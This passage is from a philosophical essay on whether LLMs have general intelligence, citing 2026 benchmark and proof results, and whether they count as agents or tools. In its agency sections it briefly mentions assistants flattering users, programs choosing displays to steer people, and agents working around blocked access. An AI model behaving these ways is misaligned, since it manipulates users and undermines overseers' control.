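AI systems have settled several famous mathematical problems since the commentary appeared. According to The Decoder, an internal OpenAI model in May 2026 disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture about how many pairs in a finite set of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes two later results in *The Mathocalypse* and *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (both 2026). In October, OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is as hard as the hardest problems in a very large class. In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP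 ≠ VNP, which implies that calculating the permanent, a quantity defined for any square table of numbers, takes a number of additions and multiplications that grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

Both of these proofs have versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Faisal (2026) mentions in *ARC Prize 2026* that the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, also produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about the distribution of prime numbers. AI systems have therefore reached the third of Chen and colleagues' levels, at least in mathematics.

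Progress on Chollet's ARC puzzles has been just as fast. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder set of these coloured-grid puzzles. The best entry in the 2025 ARC Prize competition scored 24% on the set's secret puzzles, at a computing cost of $0.20 per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Faisal reports that the 2026 winner scored 91.25%.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to find out by experiment what each move does, what the goal is and how to reach it. In tests that *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes, humans could solve every game. The leading models scored below 1% in the spring. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 of their attempts and finds that they often understood the immediate effect of a move but formed a false picture of the game as a whole. Later models did much better:

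| Model | Reported in 2026 | With ARC Prize's own harness | With the provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | May | 0.18% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

The harness controls what the model keeps from one move to the next. With ARC Prize's standard harness, GPT-6 Astra could keep only the notes it wrote. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories.

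Before releasing the games, ARC Prize tested them on about 500 members of the public. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels. The organisers had expected that machines would still need many more moves than people even when they won. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that ARC Prize revised five of its metrics after the launch, so the finer comparisons call for some caution.

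The number of moves measures how much experience of a new game a player needs before solving it, which is close to what Chollet means by learning efficiency. It does not count the enormous amount of text a model learns from in pretraining. ARC Prize also does not regard Astra's score as proof of general intelligence, because every game has fixed rules and a fixed goal, unlike most of life.

### Block's lookup table

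In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block described a lookup machine that would pass Turing's test without any intelligence. Its programmers list every possible hour-long conversation in which one side's replies are sensible. Each time the judge types a message, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything said so far and sends back the next line. Block thought that the machine had the intelligence of a toaster and that any intelligence in the conversation belonged to the programmers.

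Nobody could build a system that stored a reply for every possible conversation. If the judge had only 1,000 possible messages at each turn, a 30-turn conversation could go 1,000^30, or 10^90, different ways, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, replies that the size doesn't matter, because if an unintelligent system could in principle produce all the right outputs, then intelligence cannot consist in producing them.

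Maudlin is right about that, and his point refutes the simplest form of the problem-solving argument, which treats performance as sufficient for intelligence by definition. But Chen and colleagues need only the claim that intelligence is the best explanation of what LLMs do. A critic therefore has to offer a better explanation, and a lookup table explains the new proofs very poorly. Such a table contains only what someone has already worked out and stored, and before November 2026 nobody had a proof of VP ≠ VNP. Generating every possible text and keeping the valid proofs would fill a table, but that procedure would itself have found the proof, and it would take longer than the age of the universe.

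Maudlin's second objection doesn't depend on impossible machines. A shopper can tell at a glance that something in a grocery store is a fruit. If many people had been working hard to make objects that look like fruit, a glance would no longer be enough. Similarly, he argues, human-sounding text is weaker evidence of intelligence when it comes from an LLM than from a person, because we know that engineers built LLMs to produce such text.

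The objection that language models only imitate intelligence is a good reason to discount their conversation, since pretraining directly rewards them for imitating human text. The objection is much weaker against their proofs, because an argument that passes a proof checker is a proof, whatever produced it. The remaining question is how general the ability behind those proofs is.

### Performance and competence

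Linguists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. A tired speaker may stumble over a sentence in a language they know well, while a tourist may flawlessly recite a memorised sentence in a language they don't know. Test scores measure performance, so they can understate or overstate an LLM's competence.

A score may be too high because the training data contained the test questions or very similar ones, a problem researchers call contamination. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus add in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that developers increasingly train systems on the tests themselves or on artificial data resembling them. Secret questions reduce the problem, so ARC Prize keeps some of its games hidden.

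Researchers can also change a familiar question in a way that should make no difference. If the score falls, the system was probably relying on the wording or on a remembered answer. Mitchell discusses one such test, the kiwi problem, in The Yale Review, but the models that failed it are now old. A commenter on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, an early 2026 discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, gave a newer example. The economist Gary Smith asked LLMs to draw a possum and label parts of its body. They drew the possum well but placed the labels almost at random, so "ear" might point to a foot. Another commenter attributed the failure to the way developers had attached image software to the language model, and expected them to fix it within one to three years.

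Such examples go out of date quickly. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to above 60% in about four months, so a failure recorded in the spring of 2026 is weak evidence about models released in the autumn. The December scores are better evidence. With ARC Prize's standard harness, the best score was 81.2%, and no model had mastered games that untrained people can solve. Current models still fail at some tasks that are easy for people, at least under those conditions.

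Those conditions matter because a test can also understate a model's competence. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored poorly on the benchmark's games although it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. OpenAI then changed two settings so that the model kept its earlier reasoning and condensed its history when the history grew long. The scores tripled, and GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first.

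GPT-6 Astra shows the same pattern. Its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with ARC Prize's harness, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed, but stayed between 96.7% and 99.9% with the adapter. Constantin's headline credits this second harness with the higher score, but the adapter contains no knowledge of the games and only lets the model keep and reuse its own work. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also play badly, and if a notebook solved the problem, few people would attribute the intelligence to the notebook. The result does show that the ability belongs to a model with a working memory, not to the network alone.

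More specialised software makes the credit harder to assign. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system that was built on an open Chinese model, ran without internet access, and scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. On ARC-AGI-3, it tested guesses about each game a few moves at a time and saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs in files. Nobody trained its weights on the test games, so it learned each game while playing. But Frieder attributes the scores to many separate design and training choices, some made with these two tests in mind.

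Chollet's point about Deep Blue applies here in a weaker form, since some of the credit belongs to the engineers. Faisal mentions a network with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. The network is thousands of times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B, and its score is higher than the winning score on the secret puzzles a year earlier. A system can evidently do fairly well on one kind of unfamiliar puzzle without the wide range of abilities that Chen and colleagues have in mind.

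### Objections that better evidence could answer

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied to Chen and colleagues in *Nature* and at greater length on Marcus's blog. They mainly doubt the second premise, and think high scores are weak evidence of how a system copes with new and messy situations. They say "artificial general intelligence" originally meant flexible competence across a wide range of environments, and that recent authors have weakened it to mean success on tests.

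Their best evidence comes from an experiment in which people and LLMs judged the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. They often reached the same verdicts. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the LLMs tended to give confident verdicts even when told that the matter was uncertain. So people and LLMs reached their verdicts differently, even though the verdicts often matched. Quattrociocchi and colleagues compare this with pigeons that learned in the 1960s to pick out photographs containing people. The pigeons succeeded with photographs they had never seen, but nobody took this to show that they could reason about people in general.

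The experiment is evidence against the particular models tested. A later model could lower its confidence at the right moments, and researchers could repeat the comparison to see whether it does. The claim that LLMs struggle with long tasks also depends on which models are tested. ARC Prize designed its games to require exploration and planning over many moves, and GPT-6 Astra now plays them more efficiently than most people.

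Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite economic studies. One predicts that AI will raise total productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and another reports that only a minority of firms earn meaningful returns from it. Chen and colleagues answer that profitability is a possible result of general intelligence, not part of its definition. Many highly intelligent people would also be of little immediate use to a firm that hadn't worked out what to do with them. But the studies are relevant to reliability, since firms have an obvious reason to use a system that can do most of an employee's work without constant checking.

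Quattrociocchi and colleagues argued that the AI systems that had solved Erdős problems by early 2026 did so by rapidly searching and recombining known techniques, and that some of those problems had stayed open mainly because few people had worked on them. That was a fair description of many early results, but it does not fit the Unique Games Conjecture, which was among the most studied problems in its field. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction. Much human mathematics also combines known techniques in new ways.

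A related doubt is that LLMs only interpolate, or fill in gaps between their training examples, and cannot extrapolate beyond them. One philosopher on Leiter Reports answers that this distinction stops being useful when each example has very many features. If we have measured the heights of 100 people, a new person's height will fall between the shortest and the tallest about 98% of the time. If we measure 1,000 unrelated features, the chance that the new person falls within the known range on all of them is about 0.98^1,000, or less than one in a hundred million. Almost any new text would therefore count as extrapolation, if that means falling outside the known range on at least one feature. The philosopher thinks it more useful to ask which procedures a network has learned, and to test this by changing its internal states.

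Marcus became more favourable after GPT-6 Astra's release. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he calls it impressive and is pleased that it builds symbolic models of unfamiliar games, an approach he had recommended for years. In one game, the model kept a shorthand record of the lengths of several moving parts and the order in which to change them. He thinks the key question is how robust this ability is, and suspects it works best in fields where a program can check the answers.

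The most important remaining doubt about the evidence is its breadth, which the premise requires as well as depth. The proofs show great depth, but in one field. In mathematics, programming and games, it is clear whether each attempt succeeded, and developers can use those results in training. Most practical decisions don't have such clear results. What would count as enough evidence is partly a matter of definition. *Nature*'s headline asked about "human-level" intelligence, which *Turing cycles*, a short reply on another philosophy blog, calls a tangle of related abilities, so the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another. Each ability can still be tested separately.

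### Objections that no performance could answer

Some philosophers would reject the conclusion no matter how many problems LLMs solved. John Searle gave the most famous argument of this kind in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagines himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. Searle knows no Chinese, but he follows the rulebook, matches the shapes and passes out excellent answers in Chinese. To the people outside, the room seems to understand Chinese, but Searle understands none of it. A computer running the same program would do only what he does, so he concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

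The most common answer, the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of the room. The whole system, including the rulebook and the boxes, might understand Chinese even though he does not, just as a single brain cell understands nothing. Searle responds that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, so that he contained the whole system, and still not understand Chinese. Defenders say that his brain would then be running two systems, and that the one that understands Chinese cannot be questioned in English.

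In the robot reply, critics concede that the room lacks understanding but suggest connecting it to cameras and mechanical arms, so that the characters relate to things outside. Searle answers that the cameras would only send in more symbols for him to match. Others propose that the program should copy the brain of a Chinese speaker cell by cell. Searle imagines doing this with water pipes and valves and argues that the pipes would still not understand Chinese.

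A fourth answer, the closest to Chen and colleagues' argument, is that behaviour is our only evidence that other people understand, so we should accept the same evidence from a machine. Searle responds that he is asking what understanding is, not how we find out who has it.

Searle's Chinese room is persuasive largely because we picture a man with some cards and a book, but running a large language model by hand would look very different. To produce one token, Llama 3.1 405B performs roughly one multiplication for each of its 405 billion weights. At one multiplication per second, Searle would need nearly 13,000 years to produce a single token. This does not refute his argument, but it makes our intuitions about the room a poor guide to whether such a large process could amount to understanding.

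Searle's argument is also about understanding, which may not be the same as intelligence. If his room had produced the proof of VP ≠ VNP, he would say that nothing in the room understood it. Someone could agree and still call the room intelligent, in the sense that it can solve hard problems nobody had solved before. Anyone who thinks intelligence requires understanding will disagree, and proving more theorems shouldn't change their mind, because Searle's example already assumes that the room's answers are perfect.

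Chen and colleagues treat humans and LLMs as two black boxes and compare their outputs. In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects that only the human mind is a black box. He argues that we have to explain human behaviour by intelligence because we cannot yet explain how the mind works, but that we have another explanation for LLMs, because engineers built them and know that they work by statistically predicting tokens. To establish that an LLM has general intelligence, he says, someone would have to show that this mechanism cannot fully account for its behaviour.

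No LLM could ever meet this condition, because everything it outputs comes from its mechanism. The same rule would also imply that people are no longer intelligent once neuroscientists fully explain the brain, which suggests the rule is flawed. Explaining how a system works can be a way of explaining how its intelligence works. Engineers also lack the relevant knowledge of the mechanism. They know the training procedure and the arithmetic, but not in general which calculations in the trained weights lead to a correct proof. Leon Bergen, the linguist who co-wrote the commentary, says in Johnson's article that "we do not understand why we were successful".

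Edward Feser, a philosopher who follows Thomas Aquinas, defends a still more general argument in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (2013). It begins with an invented operation called "quaddition", which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. A calculator that has only received numbers below 57 has behaved exactly as it would if it were quadding. Feser argues that examining its circuits would not settle which operation it performs, because they show what the machine will do but not whether a surprising result would be a malfunction. He holds that a person who adds, by contrast, is definitely adding. He concludes that this kind of thought cannot be a purely physical process, which would mean that no computer could think in this way.

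The philosopher Saul Kripke first posed the puzzle about people. Everything a person has ever calculated, and everything in their brain, also seems compatible with quaddition. Feser avoids this consequence by holding that human thought is partly immaterial. Those who think that people are wholly physical need another answer, which may well apply to machines too.

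## What makes something an agent or a tool

In a broad sense, an agent chooses its actions to advance a goal, and a tool is something a person uses for their own ends. Proving a theorem or winning a game doesn't by itself show whether a system was pursuing a goal. The same thing can be both an agent and a tool, because "agent" describes how it works and "tool" describes how someone uses it. Stricter definitions of either word make it harder for something to be both, and they lead to different conclusions about LLMs.

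### Predicting behaviour from aims

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a chess program will do. We could work out its next move from the physics of the computer chips or from the program's design, but it is usually much easier to assume that the program wants to win, knows the rules and will therefore make a good move. Dennett called this the intentional stance. In his view, an agent is anything whose behavior we can best predict by ascribing beliefs and aims to it, and it doesn't need some further, more genuine desire inside.

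People readily ascribe aims to chat assistants. Suppose an assistant agrees with everything its user believes. One explanation is that it works out what the user thinks and tries to please them. Another is that the people who rated its responses during post-training preferred agreeable ones, so training made agreement more likely. Both explanations can be correct, but they have different uses. A user who thinks the assistant is trying to please them will learn to ask neutral questions, while a developer needs to know about the ratings to change the behaviour.

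The problem with this definition is that almost anything behaves as if it had some aim. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock behaves as it would if it wanted to stop the water. Dennett can answer that ascribing this aim is useless, since physics already predicts that the rock will stay where it is. But usefulness depends on who is making the prediction and what else they know, and some people want a definition that depends only on the system.

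### Responding to changed effects

Kenton and colleagues propose that an agent is a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. A rock in a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit is an agent, because it would choose other prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

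The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. There is cheese in the right-hand square with probability 0.9, and otherwise in the left-hand one. The mouse chooses a direction, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way with probability 0.25. Its chance of reaching the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it tries to go right, and 0.30 if it tries to go left.

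If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips the wrong way 75% of the time, trying to go left gives the 0.70 chance. A mouse that has had time to learn this will change direction, but a clockwork mouse built to turn right will not. The two behave identically on the original ice, so we can tell which one is an agent only when the ice changes.

Like the clockwork mouse, a thermostat does not adapt when its actions have different effects. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will keep switching it on as the room gets colder. But its designers would have wired it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The training process adapts to new effects, but the trained system generally does not,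 because its policy no longer changes.

A deployed LLM has fixed weights, but unlike a thermostat, it can adapt within a task through in-context learning. Suppose a programmer alters a coding agent's software so that the command for saving a file deletes it. If the agent notices the missing file and switches to another command, it has adapted to the command's new effect without any change to its weights. Experiments are needed to determine whether a particular system does this, and it may adapt to some kinds of change but not others.

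### Learning where actions lead

An action has instrumental value if it is worth taking for what it makes possible later. A robot in a maze may have to walk away from the exit to fetch a key. Fetching the key brings no reward by itself, so the robot will learn to do it only if its training connects it with the reward for escaping.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, defends the custom of calling reinforcement learning systems agents. These systems influence their later inputs, and Butlin argues that they learn to exploit this over a whole series of steps. A network trained by supervised learning to label photographs has no influence on which photograph comes next. It would still count as an agent on an older account by the philosopher Fred Dretske, in which learning to give particular outputs in response to particular inputs is enough for agency.

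Pretraining resembles the case of the photographs, because the next token always comes from the real text and a prediction is never rewarded for making later ones easier. A base model is therefore a poor candidate for agency on Butlin's criterion. This argument does not apply to a model trained by reinforcement learning to solve mathematical problems. An early step in its solution is rewarded only through the final answer, so training can favour steps because they lead to a correct answer.

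Butlin has since applied the criterion to LLM-based systems. Millière and Buckner think many of these systems arguably meet it, especially if developers have trained them on human preferences or given them memory and a procedure for reviewing their own work. Butlin holds that to have desires, an agent must also use its goals in practical reasoning and have acquired a coherent set of them through learning. Most LLM-based systems get their goals from designers, so they may be agents without desires.

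Some evidence suggests that LLMs at least express instrumental preferences, meaning that they value some situations for what they lead to. *Utility Engineering* (2025) describes 20 invented scenarios, each with two starting situations and two possible outcomes. Suppose one starting situation leads to the good outcome 70% of the time and the other 20% of the time. If a model values the good outcome at 10 and the bad one at 0, and its preferences are purely instrumental, it should value the starting situations at 7 and 2. The researchers estimated how much various LLMs valued the starting situations and outcomes, and found that more capable models fitted this pattern better. However, the models were judging descriptions rather than acting, and a system could give such answers by reproducing the preferences of sensible people, without choosing its own actions in the same way.

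### Degrees of agency

Engineers often use "agent" more loosely. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) traces the word in AI research back to a 1973 paper about a program component that "plays a role on cue according to a script". Anthropic now applies the word to systems in which LLMs direct their own processes and use of software. LangChain, a company that makes software for building such systems, requires only that an LLM decide the order of a program's steps. By that definition, a telephone menu would contain an agent if an LLM decided whether to connect each caller to billing or repairs.

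Bent proposes that an agent must, at minimum, make a lasting difference to its environment, pursue objectives through plans with several steps, and keep track of its environment's state between interactions. The telephone menu and a basic chatbot don't meet these requirements. Systems that do can still differ in how flexibly and independently they act, how much they learn, how complicated their goals are, and how long they can pursue those goals coherently.

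The philosopher Leonard Dung also treats agency as having several dimensions. According to Millière and Buckner, he finds that LLMs pursue objectives such as accurate prediction or reward, but have little autonomy because they wait for prompts, and little efficacy because they cannot act physically. Assessing each dimension separately is more informative than a yes or no answer. A single verdict on "LLMs" can also mislead, because a harness that lets the same network work for hours and send emails gives the system much more autonomy and efficacy.

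### Having ends of one's own

Some philosophers think these definitions leave out what matters most. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) argues that LLMs are not agents in the full sense because nothing is good or bad for them. The argument comes from a tradition that explains minds through living bodies. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that LLMs could well count as agents for anyone who thinks of the mind as information processing.

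On one account, an agent must meet three conditions. It must produce or sustain itself as something distinct from its surroundings, its goals must arise from its own need to keep going, and it must be the source of its dealings with the environment. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three. It builds its own membrane and chemical machinery. Sugar is good for it and poison is bad for it, because sugar keeps this process running and poison breaks it down. It also controls its own movement in response to that difference. By contrast, a hospital patient in a nurse's care benefits from what happens but is not acting.

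ChatGPT fails the first condition because people and data centres keep it running, and nothing it writes helps maintain it. It fails the second because its developers chose the standards used in training. Barandiaran and Almendros argue that an LLM can often identify a mistake in its answer when asked, but never notices one unprompted. Reasoning models now often correct themselves before answering, so this is no longer good evidence. The argument about where the goals come from still applies, because correcting an error does not show that anything is at stake for the system.

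Whether LLMs meet the third condition is less clear. An LLM responds to prompts, but in an agent system its own output becomes its next input, so more of what happens comes from the system. Barandiaran and Almendros say this makes it partly less reactive, but not enough for full agency. They call ChatGPT an "interlocutor automaton" and a "library-that-talks". Its behaviour has the structure of purposeful action because it learned from texts written by people with purposes.

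Barandiaran and Almendros have a good argument against treating an LLM as a living thing with interests, but it is less relevant to predicting what a system will do. A machine could persistently work around obstacles to a goal that someone else had given it, and knowing where the goal came from would not make the machine easier to stop. They claim only that LLMs lack autonomous agency, so Butlin could agree with them and still call some LLM-based systems agents.

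In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) look for a strict standard of agency that does not require life or consciousness. They start from the idea that some things are "up to" an agent. It is up to a cat whether it scratches the couch, but not whether it sheds hair. Nothing is up to an electric door, even though it interacts with its surroundings, and whether a Mars rover explores is up to people. In their model, an agent's actions and goals depend on its environment, the ways it can act, and what it has learned and achieved as an individual. Its actions also change all of these. They concluded that the LLMs of 2024 were not yet agents, but that adding memory and the ability to run experiments might make an LLM into one. Many agent systems now keep notes on their earlier work, which gives them something like an individual history, although people still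 usually set their goals.

### Displaying an action or carrying it out

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave the best-known account of the difference between tools and agents in 2012. It appears in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, part of a longer critique of a research institute that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. In his account, both kinds of program first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool displays the result in a form that a person can understand, along with likely consequences and good alternatives.

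Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps. It considers several routes, scores them by distance and likely traffic, and shows the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky notes that any set of actions, including the program's, can be described as maximising something, but says that no such goal drives the program. Many programs can work as either tools or agents. When IBM's question-answering system Watson played the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, it gave its answers aloud. It could have displayed its best candidates with a score for each and left the choice to a person.

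Karnofsky used the distinction to argue that advanced AI would be safer as tools. His definition of a tool is based on a program's design and is narrower than the everyday one. An autopilot is a tool in the everyday sense because an airline uses it for its own purposes, but it is an agent in Karnofsky's sense because it acts on its own calculations.

The line between displaying and executing is also less sharp than it looks, because displaying something is an action with effects. Stuart Armstrong raises this problem in *Tools versus agents*. The best plan for a complicated task might be a long series of technical commands that nobody can judge without a summary, so much depends on how the program chooses its summaries. It might choose them for their effect on the reader.

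A navigation program illustrates the difference. Suppose Route A would save 30 minutes, but it looks odd on the map and only half of drivers would follow it. Route B would save 20 minutes, and 90% of drivers would follow it. A program that scores each route by what would happen if the driver took it recommends A. A program that scores each recommendation by what would happen if it were displayed recommends B, which would save an average of 0.9 × 20 = 18 minutes, compared with 0.5 × 30 = 15 for A. Both programs only display a route, but the second chooses what to show in order to influence the driver, so it fits the broad definition of an agent. Whether a chat assistant is a tool in the sense Karnofsky intended therefore depends partly on how training has led it to choose its words, and not only on the fact that it just displays text.

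### Whether a tool must be wielded

Other people deny that generative AI is a tool because it does too much of the work. Jon Dron, who studies learning and technology at Athabasca University in Canada, defines a tool in *Just a metatool?* as an object with a purpose that extends what someone can do and that the person uses to act on something else. A saw is a tool when a carpenter cuts wood with it, but probably not when a musician plays it with a bow. A dish sponge is a tool because the person using it does the washing, whereas a dishwasher is an appliance because it does the washing after someone has loaded it.

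Dron thinks an LLM is like the dishwasher in this respect. The prompts are tools, since people use them to get the LLM to do something, but the LLM writes the text. An LLM also uses search engines and programming languages, so he calls it a "metatool", meaning something that uses tools to do what we ask. He worries that the word "tool" leads people to overestimate their own part in the result and how predictable it is.

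Rich Hickey, who created the programming language Clojure, similarly argued in October 2026 that LLMs are automation and not tools, because nobody can wield them. Huahai (2026), in *AI Is a Tool. Using It Well Takes Skill*, replies that automation can be a feature of a tool. A compiler translates a programmer's code into machine instructions without guidance, and a spreadsheet recalculates thousands of numbers by itself. People still wield both by choosing the inputs, checking the results and deciding what to do next. In the same way, a programmer can ask an LLM to explain some code, test the explanation, reject a proposed change and refine the request. Huahai adds that a tool that is unpredictable or hard to control is still a tool, though a worse one.

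Huahai is right that automation alone does not stop something from being a tool, and Dron himself allows that many power tools do part of the work. Huahai's reply fits an LLM that a programmer corrects every few minutes better than a system that works overnight and delivers a finished program. The programmer has delegated the overnight task, and Huahai also distinguishes skilled use from delegating work without enough understanding or oversight. But people delegate tasks to dishwashers too. All of these systems can be tools if a tool is anything that people use for their own ends. Under a narrower definition that requires a person to actively guide the tool, an LLM can be a tool while a programmer keeps correcting it, but not while it works overnight.

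Even in the wider sense, it matters whose ends a system serves. Dron complains that Amazon's search function is designed to show customers what Amazon wants them to buy. He writes that if it is anyone's tool, it is Amazon's. A chat assistant might similarly serve its user, the company that provides it, or both, and the user may not be able to tell which from the answers.

### Agents in someone's service

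A shepherd may send a dog to pen a flock. The dog watches the sheep, runs to one side when they break away and tries another approach if they stop moving. It would act differently if the sheep reacted differently, so it is an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition. The shepherd is also using the dog to get the sheep into the pen. Dron is reluctant to call a sheepdog a tool, and reserves the word for the commands, treats and training methods. But he agrees that the dog serves purposes like those of a tool, so he objects only to the word.

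The same is true of an employee. A company that hires a courier to deliver a parcel uses the courier's work for its own ends, while the courier chooses the route and deals with locked doors. Calling the courier a tool would be insulting because it suggests that the courier is nothing more, but being a tool does not rule out being an agent. Kenton and colleagues make the related point that people can be almost perfect agents in some contexts and "manipulable like tools in others".

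An agent can also work towards something other than the purpose it is used for. The sheepdog may chase a rabbit, and the courier may take a long lunch. A hammer can't depart from the carpenter's aim in this way, because it has no aim of its own. Stephen Downes, who writes about educational technology, compares working with AI to working with an animal, which can greatly extend a person's capacities but can also be capricious. We can therefore call something a tool because someone uses it for a purpose, without knowing whether it will keep to that purpose.

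### Seven cases

In the table, the chess engine is again a program like Deep Blue, and "coding agent" means an LLM-based system that edits and runs programs until they pass a set of tests. The verdicts on each criterion are for typical versions of these systems.

| System | Does ascribing aims help to predict it? (Dennett) | Would it act differently if its actions had different effects? (Kenton and colleagues) | Has it learned to choose steps for where they lead? (Butlin) | Does it display or execute? (Karnofsky) |
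|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | No | No | No | Neither: it calculates nothing |
| Thermostat | Very little | No, unless its designers count as part of the system | No: it learns nothing | It acts, but by a fixed rule and without comparing options |
| Google Maps | Somewhat | Generally no: traffic changes its routes, but it need not track how drivers react to them | Not necessarily: scoring routes does not require it | Displays |
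| Chess engine | Yes: the standard example | Only if someone updates the rules in its program | It chooses moves this way, but programmers built the method in | Either, depending on the settings |
| Base model | Mostly for the characters in its text | Little reason to expect it | No: its predictions never affected its next input in pretraining | Displays text, but not as a recommended action |
| Chat assistant | Often | Sometimes, if it learns of the change during the conversation | Arguably, after reinforcement learning | Displays |
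| Coding agent | Yes | Often, if it can see the results of its commands | Arguably, especially after training on tasks with many steps | Executes |

None of the seven meets Barandiaran and Almendros's conditions, since none sustains itself or has goals that arise from doing so. All seven can be tools in the wide sense, because people can use any of them for their own purposes.

Google Maps and a chess engine both search for the best option. People naturally attribute goals to the engine because it has an opponent and keeps playing towards a result, while a route on a screen looks like information. But a chess player can also use the engine to show good moves during training, and a car company could connect a route planner to a self-driving car. In both cases, the calculation might stay the same while the surrounding system switches between advising and acting.

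A base model can write a character's plans without sharing the character's aims. Given a story about a general planning an attack, it will continue with plausible plans, which a reader can predict by ascribing aims to the general. Given a different opening, it will write the defenders' plans just as readily. Post-training makes one character, the helpful assistant, appear far more consistently, which is a large part of why ascribing aims works better for a chat assistant than for a base model.

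### Prototypes instead of sharp categories

The linguist George Lakoff argued in *Women, Fire, and Dangerous Things* (1987) that many categories depend on good and poor examples, and that no list of conditions fits every member and nothing else. For instance, a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin. Lakoff took his title from Dyirbal, an Australian language in which one class of nouns includes women, fire and various dangerous things. These things share no single feature, but cultural stories connect them.

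"Tool" and "agent" may be categories of this kind. An assistant that corrects the spelling of a letter is close to a typical tool. If the same assistant spends a week exchanging emails with an airline to get a refund, it is close to a typical agent. On this view, the words help us explain and predict behaviour in a particular interaction, and we do not have to choose one that fits the LLM in every interaction.

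The idea explains why people who know the same facts about LLMs still argue over the words, and why Dron hesitates over vacuum cleaners. Some questions about these systems still have definite answers, however closely the systems resemble a typical agent. One is whether a coding agent will look for another way to finish its task after someone blocks its access to a file. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil want a threshold for a further reason. They say that we rely on machines but trust agents like ourselves, so people need to know when they can treat an AI system as a responsible partner and when they should keep safeguards in place. This reason supports a standard for responsible agents in particular, but their threshold also includes cats, which nobody would treat as responsible partners.

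### Agency without intelligence

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher who studies information and technology, argued in 2023 that systems such as ChatGPT can act successfully without understanding anything. He concluded that engineers have "liberated agency from intelligence", two things that used to go together. This reverses the more familiar view that an LLM is intelligent but only answers questions.

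Floridi's claim depends on a very broad notion of agency. In 2004 he and Jeff Sanders defined an agent as a system that is part of an environment and starts a change, produces an effect or exerts power there. They accepted that a person called Jan and an earthquake do not differ in this respect. Maud van Lier objects in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* (2023) that "agent" then means little more than "cause" or "force". Unlike the earthquake, Jan has some control over how he changes his surroundings. Barandiaran and Almendros make a similar point by contrasting someone who reaches for a bicycle with someone the wind pushes into it.

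Van Lier also denies that ChatGPT acts without intelligence. It writes nothing until someone gives it a prompt, and a good text usually requires a person who can tell which prompts will work and what needs correcting. She concludes that the user and the LLM together form a "collaborative agent", with the user supervising. This agent does not lack intelligence, because the user thinks.

This was a reasonable description of how people used ChatGPT in 2023. It fits current agent systems less well, because they can carry out hundreds of steps after a single instruction. If a manager asks an employee for a report and reads only the final version, we don't usually credit the manager with the thinking in it. The intelligence of the person who gave the instruction is also a poor explanation of how a system proved a theorem that no person had been able to prove.

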